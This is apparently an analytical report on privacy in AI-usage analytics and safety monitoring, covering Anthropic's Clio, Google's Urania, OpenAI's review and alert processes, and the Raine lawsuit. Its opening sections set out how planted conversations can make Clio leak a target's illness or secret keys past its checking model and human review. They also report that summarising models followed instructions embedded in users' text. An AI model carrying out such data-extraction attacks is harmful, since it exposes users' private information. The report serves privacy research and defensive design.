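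Larger samples protected people better. In another test on Claude models, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of chats that leaked fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The share would probably be lower still in the pilot studies, which each covered about 250,000 conversations. But even with 100,000, the attacker learned the right illness for two of the 100 invented people, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system has to protect everybody, not just the average user.

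The model that checks Clio's finished descriptions did not stop the attack. In a separate test with four families of models, 163 clusters revealed the illness, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often because they contained no names and only common details such as age and gender. Such details don't identify anyone to a stranger, since many 18-year-olds get fevers, but they can expose the illness to a reader who already knows that the target is 18 and has a fever.

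The attack also worked on a non-medical subject. Annamalai and colleagues invented 100 chats in which users wanted help with an app and asked for a secret access key to appear exactly as written. An attacker who knew the type of app and the company's name extracted the key from 56 of the chats.

### Whether planting is practical

Anthropic's main reply is that such an attack would be impractical on the real system. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or which questions Clio would be used to answer about them. Because Claude handles so many conversations, few of the planted ones would enter the random sample, and those few would still have to form a tight enough cluster and pass both automated checks and human review. Anthropic calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

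Annamalai and colleagues answer that giving outside researchers access to Clio changes who might attempt the attack. Someone who helps design a study, or an acquaintance, may know its questions and roughly when Anthropic will draw the sample. Anthropic's threat model covers a malicious researcher and a person who plants chats, but not the two working together. Human review might also miss the attack, because a second version hid the illness in harmless-looking descriptions. With every family of models, at least 85% of these descriptions left out the target's age, gender and symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that Clio's privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and cite Anthropic's report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

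Planting conversations also cannot make the target's own conversation more likely to be sampled. Anthropic does not publish the number of conversations from which it samples, but if it were 500 million, a sample of 250,000 would include one in every 2,000. The attacker would have to plant about 100,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 2,000 chance of being included. Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing for an attack on one particular person. It is weaker for an attacker who would be satisfied with anyone's secrets, although Annamalai and colleagues left attacks on many people at once to future work.

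The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. They also argue that other companies' systems are vulnerable in principle. An attacker's accounts can make up part of a minimum group size, such as the 100 users OpenAI required in its 2025 paper. The researchers did not test OpenAI's system, and its fixed labels leave much less room for a leak than Clio's free text.

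### Leaks without an attacker

Descriptions can also expose personal details by accident, most obviously when they quote users. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured this with canaries, which are invented strings, such as fake email addresses, that are easy to find if they leak. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations, planted canaries with a probability of 60%, grouped the conversations into clusters, and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

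Mehta then withheld all clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything from the descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number or canary. Nothing leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32.

Neither result is much evidence about Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them. The filter was also bound to do well because it included patterns for the canaries themselves. Mehta tested the two safeguards only in combination, so the filter alone might have stopped every leak without the loss of 22 clusters. On real conversations, the filter would miss identifying descriptions, such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about a startup" on a certain day.

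Clio relies on a model to leave names out, which the model can do only if it recognises them. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. They put these names into short texts that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to find the personal details. The models' recall was 20% to 40% lower for these names than for 200 popular American names. People also had difficulty with the texts, and 204 survey volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong.

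Pham and colleagues also gave Clio's summarising prompt conversations in which a user asked Claude to paraphrase such a text. On average, 3.9% of the summaries included the unusual name, despite the instruction to leave names out. When the user had also asked Claude to keep the name exactly as written, the figure rose to 18.2%, probably because the summarising model followed the user's request as if it were part of its own instructions. An ordinary user could easily cause this leak, since people often ask a chatbot not to "correct" a name.

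For popular names the figure was about 7.6% with or without that request, mostly because names such as Austin and Virginia are also places. Unusual names were therefore less well protected than popular ones only when the user had asked Claude to keep them. The checking model was also more lenient in those cases. A leak did not lower the model's privacy score about 10% of the time for unusual names, compared with less than 1% for popular ones.

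These percentages are for summaries of single conversations, and Anthropic does not publish those summaries. When Clio describes a whole cluster, it would usually omit a name that appears in only one summary, so the published descriptions should contain far fewer names.

Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote both this study and *CLIOPATRA*, and he helped develop Google's alternatives to Clio. That is a reason to check the results, which outsiders can do because Clio's prompts are public.

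### What differential privacy promises

Google's alternatives rely on differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give its standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are datasets that are identical except for one extra record, such as a conversation, in one of them. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and it must include some randomness. E is any set of possible results. Under the formula, adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ for rare exceptions. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy.

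Suppose a company publishes how many conversations in its data were about overdoses. The true count is 200 if the novelist's conversation is included and 199 if it isn't, so anyone who knew about the other 199 could tell from an exact count whether hers was there. The company therefore adds random noise, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/ε. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is included then sees a published count of 200.3.

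With ε = 1, the noise averages 1. The figure of 200.3 is e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely if the novelist's conversation is included, so the attacker's estimate rises from 50% to 73%. With ε = 5, the noise averages only 0.2. The same figure is now about 148 times as likely with her conversation as without it, and the estimate rises to 99.3%. If p is the attacker's estimate beforehand and δ is zero, the highest it can be afterwards is:

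p × e^ε ÷ (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker had planted the other 199 conversations. Clio's minimum sizes cannot rule out that kind of attack. But the example also shows that "differentially private" means little without a value for ε.

In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) explain two further properties that make the definition practical. First, nothing done to a private result afterwards weakens the guarantee unless it uses the original data, so a model can rewrite the result in any way without going back to that data. Second, privacy losses add up, so two analyses of the same data with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2.

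### How Urania works

Liu and colleagues designed Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with this guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such methods, calls it a differentially private version of Clio. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. It adds noise so that no single conversation can move a centre very much, and then assigns every conversation to the nearest one.
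3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. Another model writes a title and two sentences about the cluster using only those keywords.

The list of keywords must not reveal private information either, so Urania takes it from public conversations or selects it with a separate private method. The total ε is the sum of the ε used in each step.

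If the novelist's conversation ended up in a cluster about health, the final model might receive "medication", "dosage" and "symptoms", but it would never receive her summary. An instruction hidden in a conversation therefore couldn't make it repeat what she wrote. A sensitive word could still be on the keyword list, and differential privacy only limits the probability that the word is revealed, so Knop and Liu overstate the guarantee when they say it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data.

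Annamalai and colleagues tested this by attacking a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible illnesses. With ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. The noise often made Urania name an illness nobody in the cluster had mentioned. With ε = 50, the attacker's answers were right 58% to 100% of the time. The researchers chose these very high values of ε for comparison and say real systems would typically not use them.

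### What the guarantee costs

Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues measured what Urania loses by comparing it with a simplified imitation of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting (a total ε of about 17), Urania produced around 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the imitation's topics. At the strictest (a total ε of about 5), it produced 300 clusters and covered 8%. Liu and colleagues label the strictest setting "High Privacy", although the attacker in the example could become almost certain with an ε of 5.

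Urania's descriptions were also less specific. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the imitation of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which does not mention languages. "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list.

A model used as a judge nevertheless chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that they are better. When the judge scored the descriptions separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the missing detail would bother human readers more.

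Their own test of privacy was also weak. They created sets of 100 conversations, included one sensitive conversation in half of the sets, and tried to tell from the published descriptions which sets contained one. They scored 0.58 against the imitation of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. With only 200 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. *CLIOPATRA* gives much better evidence that Urania resists attacks, at least when ε is not extremely high.

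By 2026, Google was using Urania with a far stricter setting on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, meaning that an attacker's estimate of 50% could rise to no more than 51%. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, left out any with fewer than 50 conversations, and did not look at any images or prompts.

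Random sampling probably helps explain such a low figure, since a conversation that is unlikely to be sampled has little effect on the results on average. If a company samples one conversation in 500 and keeps its selection secret, an analysis with an ε of 3 has an overall ε of about 0.04. The paper does not compare its clusters with those of a less private system, so it is unclear how much detail was lost.

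Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, as Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. Somebody with 25 conversations in the data could have an effective ε of 25 × 0.04, or 1. Razeghi proposes a system that limits each user's total contribution, however much they write. It counts how often each subject on a fixed list occurs, adds noise to the totals, and has a model write a report based only on the noisy totals. Because the list must come from other data, such a system can't discover subjects that nobody thought to include, and discovering those is the main reason to use Clio.

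### Keeping the company's own staff out

Differential privacy limits what a publication reveals, but the company still has the conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania does not address the risks of collecting conversations in one place. Anthropic's promise that nobody reads conversations through Clio covers research runs but not the account-linked safety runs that the company's help page mentions. When a research cluster shows violations, Anthropic also shares the aggregate output with its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules (Anthropic, 2026).

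Google has built a system meant to prevent even the operator from reading users' data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system analyses transcripts from Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones. The developers wanted to find out, without reading the transcripts, whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves.

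If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some of the transcripts before uploading them and specify which programs may process them. These programs run in a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that encrypts its memory and can prove which code it is running. Another program in the same kind of hardware holds the decryption keys and gives them only to the approved programs. A small model then assigns each transcript to a topic, and the system adds noise to the totals before releasing them. Google's published example has an ε of 1. Even if an analyst had the model answer a question aimed at one person, the analyst would receive the answer only as part of a noisy total.

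Google has published the code and records the approved programs in a public log, so outsiders can check what the system is allowed to do with the transcripts. With Clio, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of who can see which data.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) treats Google itself as a possible attacker but assumes that the hardware maker does not help it. The paper acknowledges that an operator might still learn something from the length of encrypted files, the timing of the programs or their memory use. Outsiders also cannot verify that the system deletes uploads on time. The noise protects each upload separately. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as protecting each user, which is correct only if each user's data arrives in a single upload. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*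 describes another design that combines secure hardware with cryptography so that privacy depends less on any one party.

Chatbot conversations would be harder to protect this way. Recorder's transcripts start out on the user's phone, whereas ChatGPT and Claude conversations are already on the companies' servers, because the companies need them to generate answers and display the user's history. Secure hardware could keep researchers from seeing the text, but other employees with access to the stored originals could still read it.

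### Harm to a group

Clio and differential privacy both let researchers learn about groups, since that is the purpose of the research. Suppose a company reports that people who write in a certain language often ask how to stay in a country after their visa expires. Officials might then treat all speakers of that language with more suspicion, including those who have never used a chatbot. The report would not identify anybody, and removing any one person's conversations would hardly change it.

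Anthropic's threat model covers sensitive facts about small, identifiable groups but not patterns among large ones, because the research is meant to study such patterns. Anthropic leaves group privacy to the design and approval of each study. In the pilot, its legal and privacy teams reviewed the researchers' final questions. Anthropic's account of the process does not mention consulting members of the groups that the results might affect.

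Mehta warns that stigmatising descriptions could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who fears that their question will appear in published research, even anonymously, may avoid asking a chatbot about domestic violence, addiction or immigration. This is plausible, particularly as Clio's descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation, but *CanaryBench* did not measure this effect.

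Privacy protections can also harm a group by hiding it. Liu and colleagues suspect that Urania's private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though their tests cannot show which. Rare subjects seem the most likely to disappear, and Anthropic's plan to raise Clio's minimum cluster sizes would hide more of them. If a few hundred people with a rare disease were getting dangerous advice from a chatbot, their conversations might be too few to appear in the published results, and outside researchers would not find out.

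## Clio as an enforcement tool

A research run of Clio hides users' identities, so Anthropic could not use it to ban anyone. For safety work, Anthropic runs what its help page calls "a different version of Clio". This version drops two of the four privacy protections: the minimum cluster sizes and the final check for descriptions that could identify someone.

Clio's minimum number of accounts per cluster and its final privacy check would both get in the way of enforcement. If one person used 300 conversations to write fake reviews, a research run would discard the cluster because it came from a single account. The final check would remove a description that pointed to the business paying for the reviews, even though that description might be the best lead.

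| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Final privacy check of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Can these people open conversations? | No | Yes, under access controls |
| Business customers | Left out of published studies | Some included |

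The business customers in safety runs are developers who connect their own software to Claude. Both kinds of run exclude organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data. Tamkin and colleagues describe a feature called "traces", which lets authorised staff go from a cluster to sample conversations inside it. In a research run, the novelist's chat only adds one to the count for "Ask about dangerous doses of medication", but in a safety run, a staff member worried by that name could open the chat.

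Press coverage has blurred the difference between Clio's research and enforcement runs. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) presented Clio as a way to catch malicious users, but also reported that it anonymises and aggregates all the data it takes in, which is true only of research runs. Anthropic's own announcement makes the two easy to confuse. Tamkin and colleagues write near the top that human analysts see only the higher-level clusters, and explain much further down that safety staff can go on to look at individual accounts.

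### Abuse that no single conversation shows

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. Clio had grouped their conversations into one large cluster, in which many accounts asked for search keywords about the same topic. Asking for keywords is ordinary marketing, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

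A classifier that judges each conversation separately, however accurate, will miss abuse that is visible only across many conversations. Suppose 400 accounts each ask for keywords about garden sheds. The classifier would be right to label each request harmless. Clio groups the 400 summaries, so an analyst can see that there are unusually many requests about sheds. Analysts can also colour the clusters on Clio's map by size or growth rate, which makes a sudden surge easier to spot.

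Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it also caught some abusers whose formats would have evaded simple text matching.

In a second case, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but generally doesn't close an account over a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. An identical prompt is weak evidence of coordination, though, since strangers who copied it from the same forum would produce the same cluster. Anthropic says it investigated further but doesn't say what else it found. In a third case, staff followed up on heavy traffic from several accounts and found people reselling access to Claude.

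Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many accounts Anthropic removed in any of these cases, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. The cases show that the method can work, but not how often it leads staff to read the chats of people who have done nothing wrong.

Clio is also poor at finding rare dangers. It would put a single conversation about a planned attack in the nearest cluster, whose name might not reflect it, so a lone attacker is more likely to escape notice than a spammer with 400 accounts. Someone who splits a harmful project between several companies' chatbots could also escape notice.

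### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also uses Clio when it does not know what abuse to expect. One example is computer use, a feature released in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a desktop computer. Claude picked out conversations that used the feature, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Staff used the results to adjust their safeguards and act against some accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues do not say what those accounts had done.

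Before the US elections that November, a small model selected conversations related to American politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as "Assist with academic data analysis and research". When a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts.

Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic had been looking for unknown risks, but its rules already prohibited campaigning, and a classifier built to detect it could probably have found most of this activity. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic found nothing stranger, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot show that a kind of abuse is absent.

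The election runs also show why access to the account-linked mode needs tight limits. Anyone who controlled such a run could in principle list the accounts that had discussed US politics, including those of people who only wanted to know where to vote. Anthropic discussed government access to user data when it consulted civil liberties and privacy experts about Clio, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report what the experts advised.

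### Comparing Clio with the safety classifiers

Anthropic already had classifiers that flagged individual conversations, and it used Clio to look for their mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from the two weeks around the election and had a model give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

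The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the flag rate rose in exact proportion to the concern score. It compares averages for whole clusters, so it doesn't show how often the two methods agreed about individual conversations. If the classifiers flag 10 conversations in a cluster of 100 and the model gives high concern scores to 10 different ones, the two methods will appear to agree about that cluster.

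The clusters where the two methods diverged were more informative. Those with many flags but a low concern score suggested false positives. Besides CVs, these included requests about profile pictures and programming questions about security, networking and web scraping, which the classifiers sometimes mislabelled as hacking. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic's invented example lists a paladin's armour, the damage done by a flaming sword and an advantage "against chosen target", which a classifier might well flag if it didn't identify the context as a game.

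A cluster with few flags but a high concern score suggested that the classifiers had missed conversations they should have flagged. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster named "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in one named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

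Those percentages are not the classifiers' recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. If 75 of every 100 conversations in the novel cluster broke the rules, and all 60 flags were correct, recall would be 80%. Even when the classifiers missed a violation, Claude may have refused to write what the user wanted.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern score as the ground truth, so they counted the classifiers as wrong whenever the two methods disagreed. They justified this with the human check that gave a rank correlation of 0.84, but half of the 200 conversations in that check came from flagged traffic. Ranking a recipe against a threat is much easier than ranking two slightly odd chats, so agreement would probably be lower in a random sample, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

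According to the paper's main text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the concern scores, but the appendix lists the smaller Claude 3 Haiku for the same task, so it is unclear whether the people checked the right model.

The score and the classifiers also measure different things. The scoring prompt has the model rate how concerning a conversation is "from a safety perspective" and doesn't mention Anthropic's usage policy, which the classifiers are used to enforce. A spam network's request for keywords would presumably get a 1 from the model and no flag from the classifiers, so the two would agree even though both had missed the abuse.

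The false positives are convincing, because a conversation about a paladin's sword is clearly harmless. The false negatives are less certain. To measure them properly, authorised staff would have to read a sample of the unflagged conversations and judge each against the policy. Tamkin and colleagues don't report doing this.

### From a cluster to a closed account

Anthropic said in December 2024 that it took no automated enforcement action based solely on Clio's clusters. Even a small error rate would make such action unfair. If Anthropic automatically closed every account in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, and 3% of the conversations were misplaced, about 30 people would lose their accounts because of a sorting error. Others would lose theirs because they had discussed a forbidden subject for a legitimate reason, as the novelist did.

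But the rule is fairly narrow. It does not cover the ordinary classifiers, which Anthropic uses to block harmful conversations and act on them. The word "solely" would also permit an automatic ban based on a cluster combined with some other signal. Anthropic called the rule its practice "at this time" in the announcement, and did not say in its 2026 account of the pilot with outside researchers whether the rule still applies.

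Anthropic says that when a research run reveals violations of its rules, it shares the aggregated data with its Safeguards team as "a standard practice". It also calls this process important for future work with outside researchers. The team might learn how many conversations involved requests for help with a prohibited activity, but it would not receive a list of accounts.

Anthropic could, however, start a safety run on the same subject, much as staff ran Clio again on suspicious election clusters. Anthropic doesn't say whether research findings have led to such runs. If they have, a question an Oxford psychologist wrote to study users' feelings could indirectly lead Anthropic's staff to open somebody's chat.

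There is a good case for passing research findings to the Safeguards team. If a study showed that hundreds of people were using Claude to run scams, it would be irresponsible for Anthropic to publish the figure and do nothing. But research descriptions are poor grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic warns that a cluster's name can sound more severe than the typical conversation in it. The Safeguards team would need to check the conversations before acting, which it can do in a safety run.

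### Summaries of summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users. For the computer-use launch, Anthropic also built a system that examines one user's activity in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains why this was necessary with the example of a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, but thousands of clicks viewed together might reveal the difference.

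The system works in four steps:

1. A model condenses each exchange, which can include many screenshots and run to the length of a book, into a few hundred words or fewer. It records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on what the user has been doing and what harm it might cause. The report cites typical exchanges.
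3. The model also assigns the activity to a harm tier, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose which reports people should review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's others.

The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model that has misjudged a user will probably cite the exchanges that look worst. After the review, Anthropic may warn or ban the user.

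Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor flaws. If the errors are spread evenly, a report based on 300 summaries would use about 12 that were not accurate enough, though a few mistakes may matter little in a long record of similar activity.

The reports are harder to assess because Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable indicators" and say that they measured precision and recall, but do not publish the figures. Their procedure would also tend to overstate recall, because reviewers opened the original exchanges only if the report had already made them suspicious. If the summaries had left out a user's worst requests, the reviewer would have cleared the user, and the test would have counted this as correct.

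The model had instructions to look for a list of possible harms and to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. Apart from known testers, however, the worst behaviour Anthropic had seen by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic was already extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

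These reports resemble a file on an individual more than anything in Clio does. Only the Safeguards team uses them, and Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original text. Sumers and colleagues mention no way for users to read or correct what the model has written about them.

### Other ways of finding abuse

Clio and the user reports are only part of Anthropic's enforcement. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of several policies, so it doesn't show how many bans began with a Clio cluster.

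Anthropic often credits methods other than Clio in its published investigations. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and others through information other organisations shared privately. In a separate case, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations, after which Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity.

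The resale of access has since become a much larger problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese AI companies of using networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. To find these networks, Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account metadata and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation. It also uses classifiers designed to detect such copying, and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Its description of these defences does not mention Clio.

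These investigations can expose people who never chose to use Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's report describes what some of those customers were doing. One engineer had revealed internal code and working passwords while building a system for a state-owned company, believing the requests were going to Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

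## Self-harm and violence flags, human review and police referral

Anthropic's investigations of spam and fraud usually end with a warning or a closed account. Closing an account does little good when the user may be close to suicide or about to attack somebody. In some of these cases, a company may alert someone outside the company. OpenAI has described how ChatGPT's flags can lead to such an alert. In two well-known cases, OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged a user months before a death, and OpenAI alerted nobody.

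### From a flag to a human reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Classifiers and reasoning models assess what users write and how they behave. Simpler tools check for blocklisted words, or for files whose digital fingerprints match those of known harmful material.

Trained staff assess the conversations and accounts that these systems flag. They can look at the flagged exchange, the rest of the conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer who received the novelist's question about sleeping pills might also see the chats where she worked on her plot. This would further reduce her privacy but make the reviewer less likely to misjudge her.

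The reviewer can dismiss the case, decide that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or pass it on for closer review. If OpenAI bans the user, it can also ban their other accounts. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it more thoroughly and rates the risk using "structured criteria" that it has not published. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It can do so even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

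The document does not say how many conversations the systems flag, how many of those the reviewers dismiss or how many reach the police. It does describe who else OpenAI may alert, and a separate feature launched in May 2026 added the Trusted Contact:

| Who may be told | About which users | What prompts it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent | Teenagers whose account is linked to the parent's | Possible signs of acute distress | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
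| A Trusted Contact | Adults who have chosen one | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | A general reason, without chat details or transcripts |
| The police | Any user | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Not specified |

People review the case before any of these alerts, so a classifier's score alone should not send an officer to anyone's door.

The police threshold covers only harm to others. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The following month it described an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach. The April 2026 document does not announce a change for adults. If an adult seems suicidal and has not chosen a Trusted Contact, ChatGPT can suggest a helpline and OpenAI can store a safety summary, but OpenAI apparently will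 not alert anyone.

The police can also request user data from OpenAI. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says that it discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury. This appears to include danger to the user, so officers worried about a suicidal person might obtain information that OpenAI would not have volunteered.

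### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 May 2026, lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* says the contact must generally be at least 18 and accept the invitation within a week, but does not need a ChatGPT account.

If OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of suicide that may signal a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. A small, specially trained team then reviews the case and decides whether to send the alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the alert gives the general reason for concern but leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour and admits that no system is perfect. An hour is quick for a company with so many users, but it could be far too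 long in an emergency. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

The warning to the user is unusual, because most of the monitoring described so far happens without notice. It would let the novelist explain that the pills are for a character, or at least call her sister before the alert arrives. It could also lead a suicidal user to stop talking to ChatGPT at the worst moment. OpenAI has evidently decided that users who opt in to the feature should know when it might be used.

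On the same help page, OpenAI promises that if this warning does not appear, the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not get an alert. The promise seems to apply only to Trusted Contact. OpenAI's general account of its review process does not mention notifying users when staff read a flagged conversation, so staff may have read the chats of someone who has never seen the warning.

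The feature also depends on people choosing a contact before they need one. People who have no close friends or who hide their distress from family seem less likely to do so.

### How many users, and how many false alarms

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

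OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. In a footnote, it compares looking for such rare cases to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The same problem arises at OpenAI's estimated rate for suicidal planning. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These error rates are hypothetical because OpenAI does not publish its own.

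| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or about 12%. Nearly nine in ten flagged users are not at risk, although the detector is right about 99% of the people who are not at risk. For any detector of this kind:

precision = (share at risk × recall) ÷ (share at risk × recall + share not at risk × false positive rate)

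With the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.135% of the others, roughly one person in 740, if half of its flags were to be right.

Counting this detector's flags without correcting for false positives would put the share of users at risk at 1.1%, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI must either have made that correction for its own estimate or have used a much more precise detector, but it does not say which.

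Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but people can read only a limited number of cases. Among 800 million weekly users, the detector in this example would flag about 9 million a week. At ten minutes per case, OpenAI would need nearly 38,000 full-time reviewers. It therefore almost certainly sends reviewers only the most alarming cases, so they never see some users who are in real danger.

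Planned violence is presumably much rarer than suicidal planning. If 10 people in the million were planning an attack and the detector were equally accurate, it would flag 9 of them along with about 10,000 other people. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct, so if a company passed these flags straight to the police, almost everyone it reported would be someone who wasn't planning an attack.

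### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose father found the chat titled "Hanging Safety Concerns", died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%.

The complaint also alleges that the system flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. The Raines allege that during that time OpenAI never ended a conversation because of the flags or alerted Adam's parents.

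On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph that showed how he planned to kill himself, and the complaint says the system gave it a self-harm score of 0%. If this is right, a program that judged each item separately could have failed at the most dangerous moment, although counting the earlier flags would have given ample warning.

The complaint presents the monitoring as happening in real time. But somebody could also have produced these scores later, because OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation model to score any text or image, including old ones. Scores that OpenAI's servers recorded during the conversations would be evidence of what the company could have known then, whereas scores produced later from the chat history would show only what the technology could detect.

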